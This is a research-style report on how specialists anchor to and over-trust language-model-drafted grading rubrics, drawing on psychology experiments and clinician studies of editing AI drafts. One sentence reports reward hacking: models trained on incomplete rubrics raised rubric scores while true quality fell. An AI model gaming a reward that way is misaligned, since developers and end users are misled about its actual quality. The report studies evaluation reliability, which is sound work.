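# Anchoring and automation bias when specialists edit machine-drafted evaluation criteria

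## Machine-drafted rubrics and the specialist's review

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with point weights, for grading answers to one task. Each criterion is a statement that an answer meets or does not meet, such as "advises the patient not to drive until the dizziness clears". AI developers use rubrics to measure how well language models answer open-ended questions in medicine, law and other professions, and to train the models to answer them better. Good rubrics take a lot of expert time, so many developers have a language model write the first draft and ask a physician, lawyer or engineer to correct it.

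The specialist starts from a machine-drafted list of criteria. This may save hours of work without making the rubric worse. But the specialist may also accept flawed criteria, or focus on the listed ones and produce a rubric that covers less than one written from scratch. These problems could come from anchoring, in which a starting text biases later judgement towards it, and from automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's output instead of checking it.

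### Why open-ended answers need a rubric

A computer can check the answer to a maths problem against a known result and run tests on a program, but it has no such check for a reply to a parent worried about a child's fever. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, present the rubric as a middle ground between a right-or-wrong check and a bare preference for one answer over another. A second language model, the grader, scores the answer against the rubric's criteria. That score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces answers and shifts towards those that score well. Rubrics are useful even where a correct answer exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematical rubrics that penalise spurious reasoning steps, which a check of the final answer would miss.

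Gunjal and colleagues found that a model trained with one fixed list of generic criteria for every question (such as that the response is concise and that it contains correct information) did worse than models trained with a separate rubric for each question. They attribute this to generic criteria missing what a particular question requires and the mistakes people typically make on it. Writing a rubric for each question requires a large number of criteria. Their medical and science training sets hold about 20,000 questions each, with 7 to 20 criteria per question.

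### The workflow

The drafting model receives the task, often with a reference answer or source documents, and returns a list of weighted criteria. A specialist reviews the list, keeping, editing, deleting or adding criteria. The grader then applies the final list to as many answers as the developer wants to test.

For *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,346 professional tasks from ByteDance's Seed team, a model drafted each rubric from the task and an expert's reference answer. Experts then developed the criteria and set the weights, and at least one more expert in the same field reviewed the result. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 consultations to Japanese medical practice from HealthBench, a large set of conversations with physician-written rubrics. For each criterion, specialists could adopt the model's draft, use a plain translation instead, rewrite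 it or delete it. They could also add or split criteria and change the weights. In *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026), physicians marked each drafted criterion as suitable or not, edited the wording, added or removed criteria, and ranked them by importance.

In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), the criteria came from human experts, and a model only flagged possible faults. Experts reviewing a flagged criterion could keep, modify, split, merge or delete it, but none of these choices adds a new requirement. This limit would matter more with a machine draft, because the specialist would have no way to add something the model had overlooked.

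Some projects involve specialists at a different point. In *APTER* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), experts first wrote a reusable framework of professional criteria. A model then turned the relevant criteria into a rubric for each question, and the experts inspected samples. In *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026), clinical experts filtered and annotated model-generated candidates for a collection of over 60,000 criteria. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), clinicians could start from either an empty rubric or a pre-filled one.

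In that last project, 20 clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics, which the developers used to compare seven versions of a system that writes clinical notes. The comparison produced more than 216,000 scored note-rubric pairs. A mistake the specialist misses recurs every time the grader uses that rubric, and the rubric may never be read again.

### Why projects use drafts

Cost is the plainest reason to have a model draft rubrics. Shah and colleagues recorded 17.7 minutes of clinician time per accepted rubric, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour, while a model produced a rubric for about $0.02. The company that makes the note-writing system funded the work. The $0.02 doesn't include review, so the comparison doesn't show how much a project saves once a specialist has edited the draft properly. The clinicians' rubrics were also short, with a median of five criteria. *WebDevJudge* (2025), a benchmark for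 judging websites, gives 20 minutes as the time needed to write one detailed rubric, not counting research. Legal work can cost far more. The 872 tasks in *LexRubric* (2026) cost about $154,000, or roughly $177 each, for three rounds of expert work on a reference answer and a rubric.

At the clinicians' pace of 17.7 minutes per question, rubrics for the 20,000 medical questions that Gunjal and colleagues used for training would take about 5,900 hours.

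*Xpertbench* cites consistency as another motive for machine drafting, alongside saved effort. Hisada and colleagues point out that a consultation rubric contains about 13 interdependent criteria, so combining the separate work of several physicians risks contradictions. A common draft gives all the physicians the same structure.

Machine drafts can also be good. Gunjal and colleagues trained one model with physician-written rubrics and another with machine-written ones, then tested both on held-out HealthBench questions. The first scored 34.8% and the second 35.9%. The machine-written rubrics did this well only when the drafting model had seen a reference answer; without one, the score fell to 32.0%. An average over a thousand questions can hide serious gaps in individual rubrics, but the result is evidence against the view that machine drafting creates more work than it saves.

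### How a rubric becomes a score

A common scoring rule, which Nagar and colleagues use for both training and evaluation, is:

score = (points for all criteria met) ÷ (total positive points), clipped to the range 0 to 1

Criteria carry positive points when they describe something a good answer should contain and negative points when they describe an error or hazard, so an answer that "meets" a negative criterion loses points. On a rubric with 20 positive points, an answer that earns 12 and incurs a 5-point penalty scores 7/20, or 0.35. The denominator includes only the positive points, so an answer with every desirable feature and no penalties scores 1. Clipping raises any negative total to 0.

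The details vary by project. According to Hisada and colleagues, HealthBench divides in the same way for each conversation but clips only the average over all conversations, so a very bad answer can score below zero and lower the average.

For training, the order of the scores matters more than their level. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question and used a method that favours answers scoring above the rest of their group. With this method, a rubric that marks every answer 0.1 too low does little harm, but one that scores a weaker answer highest trains the model to produce more answers like it.

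### Four defects of a draft

A draft can contain a wrong criterion, one that rewards something false or penalises something true. Hisada and colleagues describe a rubric that originally penalised a statement about the ingredients of a foreign cough syrup. If the adapters had only replaced the product's name with that of the Japanese product, whose ingredients differ, the criterion would have penalised an accurate statement.

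A superfluous criterion tests something that does not matter or that another criterion already tests. Some are so easy that every answer meets them, so they add the same amount to every score and do not help distinguish between answers. A duplicate does more damage because it unintentionally doubles the weight of one requirement.

A badly weighted criterion has a sound requirement but the wrong number of points. For example, a drafting model might give as many points for a polite closing line as for mentioning a drug interaction.

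The remaining defect is a missing criterion, where the draft leaves out a requirement that matters for the task. Wang and colleagues warn that a model drafting without constraints may omit critical constraints, which leaves criteria missing, or encode inappropriate standards, which makes criteria wrong. *Rubricon* (2026), an automated system for building rubrics, handles the two defects separately. It first searches for gaps and adds criteria, then removes criteria that are misaligned or that weak and evasive answers can satisfy.

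The separate steps are justified because a missing criterion is harder to notice than a faulty one. A specialist can read a wrong, superfluous or badly weighted criterion and compare it with what they know. They have to think of a missing one unprompted, while working through a list of other things, and can correctly approve every line of the draft without noticing the omission. A second reader may not help much. The instructions for second reviewers in *Xpertbench* cover the facts, clarity and weight of each criterion, and whether it tests a single thing, all of which concern criteria already present. The grader cannot make up for the omission either, since "an evaluator cannot apply a criterion absent from its rubric" (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026, *The Coverage Selection Gap*).

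One experiment compared machine-written criteria with experts' rubrics for four tasks in due diligence, the legal and financial checking that precedes a business deal. A draft from a single request to a model missed about a fifth of the experts' criteria on average, and about a third on the worst task. Four tasks is a small sample, and the model that wrote the drafts also decided which criteria matched, with no human check. The experts' rubrics also reflect professional judgement, so another lawyer might have left out some of the "missing" criteria.

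Asking for a longer draft helps only up to a point. Karkehabadi and colleagues also ran five search procedures over the same documents and found matches for 88% of the experts' criteria. However, the pools held 336 to 478 candidates per task, while the experts' rubrics had 58 to 73 criteria. When an automatic ranking was used to cut the pool to 60 candidates, only 35% of the experts' criteria were retained. A specialist given the whole pool would have far fewer gaps to fill but hundreds of superfluous lines to read.

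### An invented example

In this invented example, a man with a sore back asks what he can do at home. The draft rubric has 30 positive points for advice on painkillers, movement, heat and rest. It lacks an 8-point criterion that a spine specialist would want, for warning him that numbness around the groin or sudden trouble passing urine calls for emergency care.

Answer A covers home treatment thoroughly and scores 27 of the 30 points, but it omits the warning. Answer B includes the warning but is less thorough, and scores 25.

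| | Draft rubric (30 points) | Complete rubric (38 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 27/30 = 0.90 | 27/38 = 0.71 |
| Answer B | 25/30 = 0.83 | 33/38 = 0.87 |

A wins under the draft, but B wins comfortably under the complete rubric. The order flips because the missing criterion is worth more than the two points that separate the answers on the draft; a 3-point criterion would have been enough. If both answers had included the warning, or neither had, the order would have stayed the same. A missing criterion therefore does harm only when answers differ on it, and a score of 0.90 gives a developer no sign of the problem.

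Comparing a rubric's scores with a specialist's own ranking of the answers can reveal the problem even if no one spots it in the list. Shah and colleagues had each clinician pick the best and worst of several notes. They accepted the clinician's rubric only if, over three runs, its lowest score for the best note exceeded its highest score for the worst. This test would catch the faulty back-pain rubric if the specialist had read A and B and preferred B. It is less useful when the worst answer is bad in many respects, because a rubric with a serious gap will still rank that answer last.

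Rubrics that specialists write from scratch have gaps too. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers inserted clinical errors into answers from established medical benchmarks, including HealthBench. They found that rubric grading could miss clinically important errors, particularly ones the rubric's writer could not have anticipated. Training can make such gaps more harmful. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that even with a strong grader, training on incomplete rubrics raised rubric scores while judges working without the rubric rated overall quality lower.

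### Terms for the reviewer's errors

Anchoring happens when a starting value or text pulls a later judgement towards it. For example, a specialist who would have given a criterion 8 points might see 4 in the draft and settle on 5. Hisada and colleagues say that a single specialist editing a draft risks anchoring to it, and they had two more physicians review each case without knowing which criteria came from the model. Hiding the source removes any special trust or distrust of the machine, but the two physicians still began from a finished list and could have anchored to it.

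Automation bias occurs when a reviewer relies on a machine's output and skips or skimps on checking it because the machine seems to have done the job, so errors get through. Anchoring, by contrast, can affect even a reviewer who checks every line carefully, and a colleague's draft can cause it as easily as a machine's.

Anchoring and automation bias can each produce two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the reviewer accepts something wrong in the draft, such as a false criterion or a bad weight. In an error of omission, the reviewer fails to add something necessary that the draft left out. An omission alone does not show that the draft caused the error, because the same specialist might have forgotten the same point when starting from a blank page. To test whether the draft was the cause, an experiment needs a from-scratch arm, a comparison group that does the same task without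 seeing a draft.

Researchers can then compare coverage, which is the share of a task's important considerations that the finished rubric includes. If they know where the defects in a draft are, perhaps because they planted them, they can also report a detection rate, which is the share of those defects that a reviewer finds and repairs.

Projects outside the laboratory more often report an edit rate, the share of drafted items that a reviewer changes. It is easy to collect, but its meaning depends on what counts as a change, since some projects count a corrected comma and others only a rewritten criterion. It is also a poor measure of whether reviewers add criteria that the draft lacks. If a draft of 20 criteria omits an emergency warning, a specialist who rewords 10 of them and misses the omission has an edit rate of 50%, while one who only adds the warning has an edit rate of zero.

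## Theory of why a draft changes what a reviewer notices

A specialist may miss a gap in a draft because they didn't check for one, or they may read every line carefully and still think of nothing to add. Psychologists have studied several processes that could explain either case, most of them long before language models existed. Their experiments used a wheel of fortune, flight simulators, diagrams of car faults, lists of words and sketches of bicycle racks. None used a rubric, so applying the findings to rubric editing takes some inference. The processes differ in which defects they would cause a specialist to miss, and in how much knowing the subject well could help.

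### Anchoring and insufficient adjustment

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. For each quantity, they first spun a wheel of fortune for a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to their own estimate. The median estimate for African countries was 25% in the group whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% in the group whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

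Starting numbers 55 points apart led to answers 20 points apart, so about 36% of an arbitrary difference carried over into the answers, even though the wheel gave no information about the United Nations.

Tversky and Kahneman attribute anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the value they are shown and stop adjusting too soon. The starting value can also come from a person's own unfinished work. They gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated too little from the result, so both groups guessed far too low, and the group that started with the smaller numbers guessed lower.

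Point weights are the part of a rubric most like these estimates, because they are numbers with no obviously right value. Anchoring predicts that specialists will adjust a bad weight in the right direction but not far enough. The same could happen to a number inside a criterion, such as how many days a patient should wait before seeing a doctor. The theory predicts less about missing criteria, which have no starting value to adjust, although the draft's length might anchor a specialist's idea of how long a rubric should be.

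Expertise probably gives only partial protection against a draft's influence. Tversky and Kahneman report that people with statistical training avoid elementary errors but make similar ones in more intricate problems when they rely on intuition. A physician may also know a lot about drug interactions but have no settled view on whether mentioning one deserves 6 points or 8. Even a leading specialist may therefore have little basis for questioning the weights in a draft.

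### Automation bias and complacency

Researchers developed the idea of automation bias largely by studying pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had pilots of aircraft with computerised displays fly scenarios in which they could make errors of omission (missing an event because the system did not point it out) and commission (acting on a wrong prompt).

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes errors of commission on simulated flights in which the warning display showed a false engine fire warning. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. The magazine suggests that self-doubt may have played a part, as well as trust in the computer. Pilots who have not followed events closely may assume that they have fallen behind and that the display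 is right. Physicians who meet an unfamiliar criterion could likewise assume that the model drew on a guideline they had missed.

In the experiment by Mosier and colleagues, holding pilots accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. Asking reviewers whether they checked each criterion is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they did.

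Complacency is a related explanation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. On this account, a physician who edits rubrics between patients is more likely to miss errors than one with a free afternoon. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that reliable systems can increase complacency, because clinicians who rarely see an error may stop looking for one. It also points out that when a tool is meant to save time, clinicians may have to review its output less carefully to get that saving.

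Automation bias could let through all four kinds of defect. It is most likely to matter for wrong criteria that take effort to check, such as a dose the specialist would have to look up, and for missing criteria, if the specialist assumes the draft covers everything. Reviewers who know enough to catch a defect can still miss it if they don't apply that knowledge. Researchers have found automation bias in professional pilots as well as students, and in two-person crews as well as people working alone, so neither seniority nor a second reader guarantees that defects will be caught.

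Alberdi et al. (2009) doubt that complacency is the right explanation for many such errors. They argue that the errors can arise from the ordinary difficulty of deciding under uncertainty, and that how people use a computer's help depends on the case, their skill and the system's design. If they are right, the same physician might rely on drafts sensibly for routine questions but badly for an unusual one, and an average over all questions would hide the difference.

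### The fault-tree experiments

A reviewer can also check the draft thoroughly but misjudge how complete it is. The nearest older parallel is research on fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when branches are missing in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012).

Their tree showed reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Some students saw the full tree, while others saw one with three of the six named branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures would fall under each branch. Students who saw a pruned tree should have included the missing branches' share in "all other problems".

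*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results for 148 students and 29 professional mechanics. In the table, the expected share is what the full-tree group gave to "other" plus what it gave to the branches missing from the pruned tree. The last column shows how much of the necessary increase people made.

| Group and missing branches | "Other", full tree | "Other", pruned tree | Expected share | Part of the increase made |
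|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

People gave most of the missing branches' share to the branches they could still see. When the starting, ignition and mischief branches were absent, students raised the battery's share from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged a starting failure from any cause to be less likely.

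The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. The figures allow a more favorable reading, since the mechanics made 41% of the necessary increase on the same pruned tree and the students made 16%. However, the two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 members. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) similarly found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased but still did not adjust fully.

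That paper also suggests that prompting reviewers could backfire. People asked for many reasons for a failure found the task hard, and they gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people asked for few. They seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that little was missing. People with less knowledge went by how easily reasons came to mind, while people with more knowledge went by the reasons they recalled. A junior reviewer told to "list ten missing criteria" might therefore conclude that the draft is nearly complete, and a senior one should be less susceptible.

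For rubrics, these experiments are mainly relevant to missing criteria. They predict that a specialist will underestimate how much a draft leaves out and stop searching early. Expertise should reduce this error but not remove it. A rubric also has no "all other problems" line, so the specialist lacks even the reminder that the students had.

A draft could also distort the weights that specialists give to criteria. Just as people assigned the missing branches' share to the visible ones, specialists may give the listed criteria importance that belongs to omitted ones. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more importance when it was presented as two separate branches. If a draft splits one requirement into two criteria, the specialist may see it as more important and leave the doubled weight in place.

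The experiment has two limits as a guide to rubric editing. Participants estimated shares, so the results do not show that they would have failed to name an ignition fault if asked what was missing. The instructions also called the branches on the chart "major deficiencies", even on the pruned trees, while warning that the branches probably did not cover everything. Participants could fairly infer that the chart included the main causes, so some of their apparent blindness to omissions may have been trust in whoever drew it.

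### Part-list cueing

A specialist who suspects a gap has to search memory for what would fill it, and the draft may make that search harder. In 1968 the psychologist Norman Slamecka reported an effect now known as part-list cueing. People study a list of words and later try to recall it, some with part of the list in front of them as a reminder and others with nothing. Those who see the reminder tend to recall fewer of the remaining words than those who don't.

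Roediger, in *Inhibition in recall from cueing with recall targets* (1973), had people study lists of words sorted into categories. At the test, some people saw only the category names, while others also saw some of the words. The second group recalled fewer of the other words in those categories. Roediger proposes that seeing a word strengthens its link to the category, which makes the rest harder to recall. A rival explanation is that seeing some items suppresses memory of the others. The loss can last into a later test with different prompts, which favours suppression. It also suggests that putting the draft away after reading it may not fully restore a specialist's recall.

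Part-list cueing applies only to criteria missing from the draft. A draft that names three painkillers might make it harder for a specialist to think of a fourth, whereas a draft with only the heading "painkillers" should avoid this effect.

An edited rubric can cover more than one written from scratch even if the draft reduces what the specialist recalls. Suppose that 20 points matter for a task and that a specialist working alone would recall 12 of them, or 60%. A draft supplies 14, and seeing it cuts the specialist's recall of the other six from 60% to 40%. The edited rubric then covers 14 + 2.4 = 16.4 points on average, compared with 12 for the specialist alone. With these figures, the draft lowers coverage only if it supplies fewer than seven of the 20 points. But if the draft contains only points that the specialist would have recalled anyway, it adds no coverage, and any loss of recall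 makes the rubric narrower. Researchers therefore need to know which points a draft supplies as well as how many.

Expertise could strengthen or weaken the effect. Most of these experiments used word lists that people had just learned, whereas a specialist draws on knowledge built up over years. The effect also appears when people retrieve general knowledge, so long familiarity does not rule it out. But a cue can help if it belongs to a group that the person already stores as a unit. In *Reexamination of trace storage in free recall* (1975), people sorted 84 unrelated words into 28 groups of three, then recalled them without cues, with two words from the same group, or with pairs mixed at random. The results indicated that people store such groups together and can reach them through suitable cues. A spine specialist who reads a criterion about trouble passing urine may think at once of numbness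 around the groin, because both are signs of the same emergency. The criterion would not prompt that thought in a generalist who has never linked the two.

Editing a draft may also leave the specialist with a weaker memory of the rubric. AHRQ cites the generation effect, in which people remember information better when they produce it than when they read it, and warns that clinicians may remember less about patients whose notes they did not write. AHRQ does not discuss rubrics, but a rubric editor could also forget earlier criteria and miss a duplicate further down.

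### Design fixation

Design fixation affects the new material people produce after seeing an example. In the standard experiments, Jansson and Smith (1991) set design problems such as a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof coffee cup. Half of the participants received a picture of an example design with the problem, and the other half received only the problem. According to *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, people who had seen the example included its features unusually often in their own designs across four problems, even when those features were flawed.

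The researchers counted how many designs each person produced and how many of those designs repeated particular features of the example. For the bicycle rack, those features included suction cups and rails for the tyres. The groups were small. For the measuring cup, 15 students worked without the example and 16 with it, according to 导图社区's *Design fixation*, a reader's outline of the paper on a Chinese mind-mapping site.

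Fixation could cause both errors and omissions in the criteria a specialist adds. The specialist might carry a mistaken assumption from the draft into a new criterion, much as the designers copied a flaw. The additions might also follow the draft's pattern. If every drafted criterion names a fact that the answer should mention, the specialist may add more facts and never think of penalising a dangerous instruction or rewarding a question about the patient's other medicines. A count of the added criteria would not reveal this, because the specialist could add many and still leave out whole kinds of requirement. AHRQ describes a similar risk in diagnosis, where a clinician may be less likely to consider less common alternatives once an AI system has suggested something plausible.

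Experience seems unlikely to prevent fixation. Most of Jansson and Smith's participants were senior mechanical engineering students, but *Idea Fixation in Design* notes that the researchers also tested professional engineers and found the same effect.

Later studies of fixation have produced differing results, and its cause remains open. The subtitle of *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation* gives "a product of sampling probability" as an alternative to unconscious conformity. If people draw on whatever ideas are in mind, a recently seen feature is more likely to come up even if they are not attached to it. The comparison with rubrics is also imperfect. Designers in these experiments were supposed to produce new ideas, so repeating the example counted against them, but a rubric does not have to be original, and a specialist who repeats a sound criterion has not made a mistake.

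### Following the draft as rational use of advice

A specialist who moves towards a competent draft may be taking good advice. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, argues that researchers too readily call this a bias. The wheel of fortune was a clean test of anchoring because its number was meaningless, but a model's recommendation usually contains information. Someone valuing a four-bedroom house can sensibly start from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door. Collins also cites an argument by Griffiths and colleagues that adjusting from an anchor can be the best available strategy, taking mental effort into account.

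Collins responds to experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, who told participants that a model was 85% accurate when it was much worse. Collins argues that people who believe such a figure have good reason to follow the model, and that following it helped the participants whenever it was right.

A simple formula shows what is at stake when a specialist revises a weight:

final weight = *w* × draft's weight + (1 − *w*) × specialist's own weight

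Here *w* measures reliance on the draft, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. A specialist who would have given 8 points, sees 4 in the draft and settles on 5 has a *w* of 0.75. If both figures are unbiased estimates with independent errors, the most accurate weighted average weights each in inverse proportion to its error variance. A *w* of 0.75 is then correct if the draft's error variance is a third of the specialist's, and too high if the specialist is more accurate than the draft. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, the correct *w* was 0, but participants behaved as though it were about 0.36. Bias is the amount by which *w* exceeds its correct value, so a researcher cannot identify it from *w* alone.

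The absence of a criterion can also be evidence. Suppose a specialist thinks it 70% likely that a rubric needs a certain criterion, then sees that the draft lacks it. Assume that the model includes 80% of necessary criteria, roughly the average that Karkehabadi and colleagues found for drafts from a single request, and 10% of the unnecessary ones that a specialist might consider. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the criterion is necessary falls to

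(0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.34

Leaving it out could now be reasonable, but a one-in-three chance that an emergency warning matters is reason enough to include it.

This defence works for a criterion that the specialist considered and rejected, but less well for one that never came to mind, because the specialist had no opinion to revise. The specialist might still have had a sensible reason to stop searching, such as having forty more rubrics to edit that week. But a choice that is reasonable for the specialist can leave the developer with a worse rubric, and the developer needs to know that whether or not anyone was biased.

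Collins goes further and suggests that people more often rely on AI advice too little. Collins cites a reanalysis of forecasting data from Dietvorst and colleagues, in which some participants chose to use a statistical model. Those who could change ten of its forecasts made them less accurate on average, while those who could only adjust forecasts by up to ten points did about as well as the model. Collins also cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone, except in creative tasks. The forecasting result supports the claim more directly, because a team can also do worse than its better member when a strong specialist defers to a weak model. But forecasting differs from rubric editing, since a forecaster only has to accept or change a given number, while a rubric editor also has to notice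 missing criteria.

### How an experiment could tell the two apart

Bias toward a draft and good use of its advice both keep the edited version closer to the draft, so researchers cannot tell them apart by measuring only how much a reviewer changed. They also need a way to know when the draft is wrong.

Researchers can plant errors in the draft. For a fair test, they should first confirm that comparable specialists reject the same faulty criterion when they see it on its own. If specialists then approve it as part of a draft, the draft has kept them from making a judgement they were able to make. Collins's objection still has some force, since anyone who relies sensibly on a usually reliable source will miss a few errors. The draft should therefore contain a realistic proportion of sound criteria, and the researchers should be honest about its reliability. They should also count the good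 criteria that specialists wrongly delete, because a warning that makes reviewers suspicious of everything could raise the detection rate and still produce worse rubrics.

A study that deliberately leaves requirements out of the draft needs a comparison group that writes rubrics from scratch. It also needs an independent standard, such as a list of requirements from experts who saw neither the draft nor the finished rubrics, because judges who work from the draft could miss the same requirements. If the editors' rubrics are closer to the draft and cover less of the standard than those written from scratch, the draft has done harm. If they cover as much or more, the editors used the draft well, even if they left most lines unchanged.

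Researchers could test for anchoring on weights with a close variant of the wheel-of-fortune experiment. They could give two groups of reviewers the same criteria with different, randomly drawn weights, and tell both groups that the weights are random. A systematic difference between the groups' final weights would then be anchoring, because the reviewers would have no reason to treat random weights as advice.

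## Experiments in which clinicians correct AI-drafted messages and notes

Drafting replies to patients' messages was among the first uses of language models in hospitals, and studies of it provide some of the closest controlled evidence on how specialists edit machine-drafted text. Like a rubric editor, the clinician reads a fluent draft on a familiar subject, keeps what is sound, changes what is wrong and adds what is missing. Some studies used drafts with known errors and others included a comparison with writing from scratch, but few did both.

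### Four faulty drafts among eighteen

In a simulation published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Biro and Ratwani describe in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, an account of their own study. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that one draft had a typing mistake in the name of a medicine and another attributed a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach virus.

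| Error in the draft | Reviewer's error if it stays | Physicians who missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Typing mistake in a medicine's name | Commission | About 13 of 20 |
| Outdated COVID-19 vaccination advice | Commission | About 13 of 20 |
| Wrong urgency for a possible blood clot | Commission, or omission if the draft gave no warning | About 13 of 20 |
| No mention of possible ketoacidosis | Mainly omission | 15 of 20 |

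The ketoacidosis figure is a direct count from Medical Economics. The other three are estimates based on PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, which reports that at least 13 physicians missed each error and that the average physician missed 66.6% of them. That average is about 53 misses in 80 chances. Subtracting the ketoacidosis misses leaves roughly 13 for each of the other three errors. One physician caught all four errors.

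Slightly fewer physicians caught the ketoacidosis omission than the other errors, but a difference of two physicians could easily be chance. The draft also gave a wrong explanation for the child's symptoms, so a physician could have caught the problem by objecting to that explanation. The misspelt medicine is better evidence of how the physicians read the drafts. Noticing it takes little clinical judgement, so physicians who left it in are unlikely to have done so out of ignorance.

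Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, another four to eight must have edited the draft but left the error in place. They read the message closely enough to improve it, but focused on other parts of it.

Of the same 20 physicians, 19 called the drafts helpful, 18 said they were trustworthy, 16 said they reduced mental workload and 15 considered them safe to use. At least 17 physicians therefore trusted the drafts and also let an error through. Some of that trust was reasonable, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no such error. The researchers suggest that this reliability may have lowered the physicians' vigilance, an explanation known as complacency. Biro and Ratwani also mention automation bias, confirmation bias and fixation on the diagnosis the draft implies. The experiment can't separate these explanations,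 because it did not vary the drafts' reliability or the physicians' workload.

The study also had no arm in which physicians wrote replies from scratch, so it does not show how many of the 15 who missed the ketoacidosis would have recognised it from the message alone, though many probably would have. Biro and Ratwani propose that software could highlight critical passages, such as the names of medicines, for the physician to verify. This might have helped with the typing mistake, but not with the ketoacidosis, because the draft never mentioned it.

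### Replies that resembled GPT-4's drafts

In an earlier experiment, *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to generate 100 questions from imaginary cancer patients and a draft answer to each. An oncologist checked the questions. Six radiation oncologists first answered 26 questions each as they would in practice, then edited GPT-4's answers until they were fit to send, without being told who or what had written them. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where the study took place, the physicians thought a human had written 31% of the drafts.

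The physicians' unaided replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. Chen and colleagues also sorted the content into ten categories, such as education, self-management advice and instructions to come in for an exam. The distribution of content across these categories differed significantly between the edited and unaided replies, but not between the edited replies and the drafts (p = 0.81). This does not prove that the edited replies and the drafts had the same content, but together with the word counts it leaves little doubt that the edited replies were more like the drafts than the unaided replies.

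The physicians also agreed with one another more on clinical content when they edited the draft than when they wrote unaided. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, was 0.10 for unaided replies and 0.52 for edited ones. Chen and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the physicians had adopted GPT-4's assessment of the case as well as its wording.

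Much of the draft text that the physicians kept may have been worth keeping. They judged 58.3% of the drafts acceptable without changes and 82.1% safe. The drafts contained more education and more advice on what to do if the patient's condition got worse than the physicians' own replies. But they less often included instructions to come in, urgently or otherwise, or an account of what the clinician would do next. The physicians judged that 7.1% of the drafts risked severe harm if sent unedited and that one risked death, mostly because the draft was wrong about how urgent the case was or failed to convey it. An editor who keeps the overall structure of such a draft could leave out the instruction they would have put first if writing from scratch.

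This 2023 work compared the content of the replies, so it does not settle whether the edited replies were better for patients. Later experiments with blinded raters address that question.

### Quality against a from-scratch arm

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) asked six emergency physicians in Seoul to write discharge notes for 50 cases, then, after an hour's break, to edit a model's drafts for the same cases. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned physicians to edit drafts or write from scratch. Seventeen completed the trial, each producing a discharge summary and a referral letter for six simulated eye patients. In both studies, raters scored the documents without knowing how they were produced.

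| Measure | From scratch | Unedited draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues: completeness (1–5) | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Song and colleagues: correctness (1–5) | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Song and colleagues: conciseness (1–5) | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Takayama and colleagues: discharge summaries, overall (0–10) | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Takayama and colleagues: referral letters, overall (0–10) | 6.8 | 5.3 | 8.0 |

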